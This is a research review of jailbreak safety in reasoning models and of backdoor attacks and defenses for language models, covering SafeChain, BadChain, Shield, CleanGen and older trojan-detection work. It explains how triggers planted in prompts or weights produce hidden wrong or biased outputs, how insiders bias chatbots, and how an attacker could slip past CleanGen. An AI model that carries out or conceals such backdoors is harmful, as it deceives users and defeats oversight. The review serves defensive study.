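Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, which gives them more room both to notice that a request is harmful and to write something harmful. In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested twelve such models on 310 harmful requests from StrongReject and 250 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak. They used Llama Guard to judge the reasoning and the answer together, after finding that it agreed with human labels 88.2% of the time, compared with 70.2% for matching refusal phrases.

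No model did well on both tests. QwQ responded safely to 97.1% of the StrongReject requests but only 64.0% of the jailbreaks. DeepSeek-R1 responded safely to 84.7% of the StrongReject requests and 62.8% of the jailbreaks. Smaller models that DeepSeek had trained to reason in the same way mostly did worse, and the smallest responded safely to 19.2% of the StrongReject requests.

The researchers also compared R1-70B, the 70-billion-parameter version, with the Llama 3.3 model DeepSeek had built it from, and concluded that the reasoning training had made it less safe. Reasoning itself may not be the cause, since further training on almost any material can weaken refusals. In the lab's later SoSBench tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was much safer when it reasoned first. Reasoning can evidently make a model more or less safe, probably depending on how the developer trained it.

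Jiang and colleagues then changed the amount of reasoning without retraining the models. ZeroThink starts the response with an empty reasoning section, so the model goes straight to the answer. LessThink supplies one short thought, and MoreThink makes the model keep reasoning when it would otherwise stop. ZeroThink grew out of ChatBug, which also puts text in the model's turn, and uses the same weakness for defense. The table shows the share of safe responses.

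| Model and test | Usual reasoning | ZeroThink | LessThink | MoreThink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B, StrongReject | 36.4% | 99.7% | 94.2% | 42.2% |
| R1-7B, WildJailbreak | 49.6% | 89.2% | 64.0% | 52.0% |
| R1-70B, StrongReject | 55.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 86.9% |
| R1-70B, WildJailbreak | 67.2% | 98.8% | 94.8% | 73.6% |

Part of ZeroThink's gain comes from how the researchers measured safety. Across the R1 models, 22.4% of the StrongReject responses combined unsafe reasoning with a safe answer, and removing the reasoning automatically makes such a response safe. But the answers themselves must have become safer too, because another 36.5% of the responses had unsafe answers, far more than the share of responses that remained unsafe under ZeroThink.

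Surprisingly, both less and more reasoning helped. Jiang and colleagues suggest that without reasoning, a model falls back on the refusals it learned earlier, while very long reasoning lets it revise its earlier reasoning. They did not test either explanation. They also did not measure how well the models solved problems under ZeroThink, although they note that it gives up the benefits of reasoning. MoreThink keeps those benefits but can require 10,000 tokens of reasoning for one answer. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) uses ZeroThink and LessThink as baselines for a newer method, SafeThink.

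To improve safety without giving up reasoning, the team built a training set, also called SafeChain. They had R1-70B answer 50,000 WildJailbreak prompts five times each. If all five answers to a prompt were safe, they kept one of them. This left 40,000 examples with full chains of thought. For comparison, they trained other copies of the models on the same prompts with GPT-3.5's answers, which contain no chains of thought.

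With GPT-3.5's answers, R1-7B's share of safe responses on StrongReject rose from 36.4% to 95.2%, but its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.3% to 14.5%. With the SafeChain data, the programming score held at 39.6%, but only 53.4% of the StrongReject responses were safe. The pattern was similar for R1-8B, whose share of safe responses rose from 46.6% to 62.3% with SafeChain and to 98.1% with GPT-3.5's answers.

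## Backdoors in prompts and models

A backdoor is hidden behavior that someone plants so that it appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. The person using the model is more often the victim of a backdoor, whereas a jailbreak usually comes from that person. Without the trigger, the model answers as usual, so it can pass ordinary tests. Safety training may not help either, because the planted behavior can look harmless, such as recommending a certain brand or getting a calculation wrong.

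Most backdoor attacks tamper with a model's training data or with its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Every copy of the model then contains the backdoor. Attackers can also tamper with the prompt. This affects only conversations that use that prompt, but it works on commercial models whose weights and training data attackers can't access.

### BadChain

People often put a few worked examples in a prompt to show a model how to reason through a problem. *BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, ICLR 2024) showed that tampering with these examples can make a model give a wrong answer whenever the question contains a trigger.

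The attacker needs no access to the weights or training data but must be able to change the user's prompt. Xiang and colleagues suggest that the user might buy prompts from a malicious service, or that someone might break into a chatbot and alter prompts on their way to the model. Both are possible, but an attacker who can rewrite every prompt could also cause wrong answers more directly. A backdoor is harder to notice, though, because a customer who tries out the prompt sees normal answers. The attacker also has to get the trigger into the question, which is easy for someone who intercepts messages but harder for a service that only sells prompts.

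The researchers tested four models on three sets of math problems, two sets of commonsense questions and a letter puzzle. They used two prompting strategies, one in which the model writes a single chain of thought and another, called self-consistency, in which it answers ten times and the researchers take the most common answer.

The table shows averages over all tasks, strategies and triggers. The attack success rate is based on how often the planted error appears in the model's reasoning. The last column counts only responses that end in the exact wrong answer the attacker wanted.

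| Model | Accuracy, clean examples | Accuracy, tampered examples but no trigger | Attack success rate | Attacker's exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 57.9% | 50.3% | 76.6% | 38.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 66.4% | 63.7% | 87.1% | 56.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.1% | 73.2% | 85.1% | 64.2% |
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 88.1% | 97.0% | 83.1% |

An earlier attack through worked examples never succeeded more than 18.3% of the time on these tasks.

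The backdoor barely reduced GPT-4's accuracy when the trigger was absent, but it reduced Llama 2's by almost eight percentage points on average. Xiang and colleagues call the loss negligible in most cases, but on one set of math problems Llama 2's accuracy fell from 49.6% to 30.5%, which a careful user might notice.

The team also tried two defenses on GPT-4. Shuffling the order of the reasoning steps in the examples cut the average attack success rate from 94% to 48%. Shuffling all the words in those steps cut it to 5%, but lowered accuracy on clean prompts from 87% to 63%. Xiang and colleagues conclude that neither defense is effective overall. However, almost all of the accuracy lost from shuffling words was on the math problems and the letter puzzle. On the two sets of commonsense questions, shuffling words cut the attack success rate from over 99% to 5.3% and 0.7%, and accuracy fell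 by less than four points. A user with a capable model could also leave out examples from an untrusted source.

### Are stronger reasoners more vulnerable?

Xiang and colleagues concluded that models with stronger reasoning are more susceptible to BadChain. GPT-4 was both the most accurate model and the most vulnerable, and self-consistency, which improves reasoning, left the attack success rate the same or higher in 41 of 48 comparisons. But PaLM 2 was less accurate than GPT-3.5 and slightly more vulnerable, and four models are too few to establish a trend. How often a model gave the attacker's exact answer is even weaker evidence, because the model usually has to find the right answer before it can corrupt it. On the hardest math problems, Llama 2 gave that answer less than 7% of the time, partly because it seldom solved them.

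Other researchers have found a similar pattern. *ELBA-Bench* (2025), a comparison of backdoor attacks, found that BadChain was the most effective on reasoning tasks and that more advanced models were more vulnerable to it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites the same finding from another benchmark, BackdoorLLM. *DarkMind* (2025) describes a related attack through the instructions of customized chatbots. On commonsense questions, it produced the attacker's answer 26.0% of the time on GPT-3.5, 68.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 72.0% on o1. In the same study, BadChain's success rate on GPT-4o was only 52% when the trigger was a common word.

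Tests on small reasoning models complicate this picture. In *Thought Purity*, Xue, Bi and colleagues (2025) ran BadChain on three models with eight billion parameters each. Llama 3.1 is an ordinary chat model, R1-8B is a Llama model that DeepSeek trained to reason at length, and Qwen3 is a reasoning model from a different family. The table shows BadChain's success rates on each model.

| Task | Llama 3.1 | R1-8B | Qwen3 |
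|---|---|---|---|
| Letter puzzle | 44.7% | 47.3% | 78.0% |
| Commonsense, multiple choice | 37.2% | 27.7% | 69.2% |
| Math problems | 83.8% | 29.4% | 62.8% |
| Commonsense, true or false | 68.5% | 38.5% | 90.2% |

R1-8B was less vulnerable than Llama 3.1 on three of the four tasks, and Qwen3 was more vulnerable on three, so training a model to reason does not reliably make it easier to attack. Qwen3 may follow the pattern in the examples more faithfully, though the experiment can't show this. Both reasoning models are small and date from the first half of 2025, so their results are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

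Xue and colleagues also trained the models to flag suspicious reasoning and recover the right answer. They report a significant drop in attack success, but on the two reasoning models it fell by at most four points and in one case rose by four. *Critical-CoT* (2026) tests a later defense against BadChain-style prompts and measures whether the model detects the planted step.

Backdoors in the training data of reasoning models have had mixed success. *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (2025) found that a backdoor planted only in a model's chains of thought often did not affect the final answer, because the answer did not follow from the written reasoning. This disconnect protects against such attacks but makes the chain of thought a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. Other attacks change how much a model reasons. The attack in *To Think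 or Not to Think* (2025) makes open models skip reasoning when the trigger appears, and *BadThink* (2025) makes them reason far too long.

### Applications between the user and the model

BadChain's attacker needs a position between the user and the model, which many companies already have. A shopping chatbot, for example, takes a customer's question, adds product information, sends the result to a language model and passes back the answer. Neither the customer nor the model's provider can see both the original question and the prompt the model received.

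Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Applications*, studied attacks on applications that pass messages between a user and a language model. An insider, such as the application's developer or someone who has taken it over, can change messages in both directions. An outsider can only corrupt the database the application gets its information from. The researchers assumed that the user and the model's provider are honest.

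The team built a shopping chatbot on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and tried to make it favor one product over another. With no attack, human reviewers found this bias at most 2% of the time. When the insider changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that an application gives a model, the rate was 97% with GPT-3.5 and 100% with GPT-4. The high rates are unsurprising because system prompts exist to let developers steer a model. The result mainly shows that the provider's restrictions did not stop a developer from using that control against customers.

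The outsider's attack also worked well, with toxic material in the database leading to toxic responses 78% to 100% of the time. Jiang and colleagues sorted this material by toxicity using Perspective, the service that Poovendran's team had evaded in 2017. Text with low scores worked better than text with high scores, probably because OpenAI's restrictions caught some of the blatantly toxic material.

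Their defense, Shield, is meant to guarantee four properties:

- **Integrity:** nobody can alter the messages of the user or the model without detection.
- **Source identification:** the user and the model can check who sent a message.
- **Attack detectability:** the system detects attacks with high accuracy.
- **Utility preservation:** the application stays useful.

Shield runs in front of the model and relies on digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that no longer match if the message changes. The user signs the question, and the application must pass on the signed original along with its own version. Shield checks the signature and prompts the model to judge whether the application has distorted the question. If it has, the model answers the original instead. Shield similarly compares the model's answer with the application's edited version, then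 signs the one it accepts so that the user can verify it.

Jiang and colleagues proved that Shield provides integrity and source identification. The other two properties depend on the model's judgment, so the team could only measure them. In the shopping tests, GPT-4 detected 99% to 100% of attacks and GPT-3.5 detected 71% to 100%. With no attack, at least 94% of responses addressed the user's question. But a false alarm would still produce an answer to that question, so this figure does not show how often Shield discarded useful product information.

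Shield could detect when someone intercepts a question and alters it. It would probably not help a user who unknowingly buys a prompt with tampered examples, because the user would sign the whole prompt and the signature would be valid.

### CleanGen

People who download a public model usually can't inspect its training data, so they can't rule out a backdoor in its weights. *CleanGen* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defends against such backdoors by comparing the probabilities of two models, as SafeDecoding does, but it checks the whole response.

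The target model is the one that may have a backdoor. The reference model can be less capable, but it must split text into the same tokens and must not have the same backdoor. For each token that the target model proposes, CleanGen calculates a suspicion score:

score = target model's probability ÷ reference model's probability

If the score is 20 or more, CleanGen discards the token and uses the reference model to choose another. Suppose the target model gives a token a probability of 0.90. If the reference model gives it 0.01, the score is 90 and CleanGen replaces it, but if the reference model gives it 0.30, the score is only 3 and the token stays. Since a probability can't exceed 1, CleanGen never replaces a token to which the reference model gives a probability above 0.05. The target model's tokens therefore only have to be plausible under the reference model, which helps explain why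 a weaker model is good enough.

To save time, the target model drafts several tokens and the reference model checks them all in one pass. A longer draft needs fewer checks but wastes more work when CleanGen rejects an early token, because everything after that token has to go too. If each token has the same independent chance *q* of rejection and the draft has *k* tokens, the time per token compared with no defense is roughly:

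(*k* + 1)*q* ÷ (1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*)

Li and colleagues measured *q* at 0.089, which makes four tokens the best draft length. This matched their timings, in which generation took 1.85 times as long with one-token drafts, 1.30 times with four and 1.93 times with twenty.

Poovendran and his coauthors tested CleanGen on published models with five backdoors. The attack success rate here is the share of responses that contained the content the attacker wanted. The MT-Bench scores cover only the first turn of each conversation.

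| Backdoor's effect | Attack success rate | MT-Bench score | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased sentiment | 35% → 2% | 5.08 → 5.11 | 1.50× |
| Unwanted code | 45% → 0% | 5.02 → 5.14 | 1.30× |
| Brand promotion | 20% → 0% | 6.10 → 6.09 | 1.21× |
| Harmful content, several turns | 65% → 2% | 6.31 → 6.30 | 1.19× |
| Harmful content, one turn | 77% → 3% | 5.81 → 5.77 | 1.32× |

Some of the five other defenses matched CleanGen on individual attacks, but none did well on all of them. Removing some of the network's weights also stopped the unwanted code, but it cut the MT-Bench score to 2.90. Further training on clean data stopped the brand promotion without making the model less helpful, but the multi-turn backdoor still worked 76% of the time.

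CleanGen fails to block the attacker's words if the reference model has the same backdoor, because both models then give those words a high probability and the score stays low. Li and colleagues list this as a limitation but did not test it. When they used reference models with other attackers' backdoors, the attack success rate was at most 5%.

A shared backdoor is a realistic worry because the need for matching tokens favors two models from the same family. The target and reference models in these experiments were all versions of Llama, so a backdoor in the original Llama could have ended up in both. CleanGen would probably not stop BadChain either, since the reference model would receive the same tampered examples. An attacker who knew about the threshold could also aim for a subtler effect, using words to which the reference model assigns a reasonable probability.

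### Earlier defenses for classifiers and shared training

Before these projects, the group studied backdoors, also called trojans, in models that classify images, sounds and other data. In *MDTD*, Rajabi, Niu and colleagues (2023) assume that an attacker has trained the model and that the user has a small set of clean inputs but knows nothing about the trigger. They found that inputs with a trigger tend to lie unusually far from the model's decision boundary, so changing the model's answer takes more noise. MDTD estimates how much noise each input needs and rejects inputs whose estimates differ too much from those of the clean set.

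The researchers scored detectors from 0 to 1 on a measure that combines detections with false alarms. They report that MDTD did best in almost all of the image tests, but their table shows it ahead in 20 of 30, even counting the best of its three versions in each. Most of the losses were to a method that needs the whole training set and failed completely on pictures of flowers. MDTD also did poorly on flowers when the trigger was a white square, perhaps because some clean pictures showed white flowers. Attackers who knew about MDTD could retrain their model to lower the detection rate, but this also made the model worse at its normal task or the trigger less effective.

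Two papers called *Game of Trojans* reach more pessimistic conclusions. Both describe a game between an attacker who keeps adjusting the model and a defender who looks for signs of a backdoor in its outputs. Sahabandu, Rajabi and colleagues (2022) found that the attacker needs to put the trigger in only about 5% of the training samples and wins with probability one. Sahabandu, Niu and colleagues (2024) proved that at the game's optimal solution, clean and backdoored models produce identical outputs, so the detector can't tell them apart.

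Their experiments were less one-sided, and the results depended largely on whether the attacker or the defender adapted last. They measured detection on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A leading detector scored between 0.94 and 1 against ordinary backdoors, but close to 0 when the attacker made the last adjustment. When the defender retrained last, the score recovered to between 0.62 and 0.88 in seven of eight tests. The outputs evidently still differed, so the attacker had not reached the solution in the proof.

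In *FedGame*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues applied the same approach to federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model and send their updates to a central server. They assume an attacker controls some of the devices, 60% by default, and adapts to the defense. The server has a small clean dataset but doesn't know which devices to trust. In each round, it combines all the updates into a test model and uses that model to reconstruct the likely trigger. It then gives less weight to devices whose models react to that trigger.

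In one attack on an image classifier, the trigger worked at least 95% of the time against six other defenses but only 9% to 12% of the time against FedGame, about the same as with no attack. The classifier's accuracy on clean images was about 74%, compared with 80% to 81% for ordinary training without an attack. Jia and colleagues also proved a limit on how far the attack can shift the final model, but the proof assumes a loss function with a single lowest point, which neural networks generally don't have. Other researchers continue to use game theory for this problem. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) combines it with a system that tracks each device's reputation.
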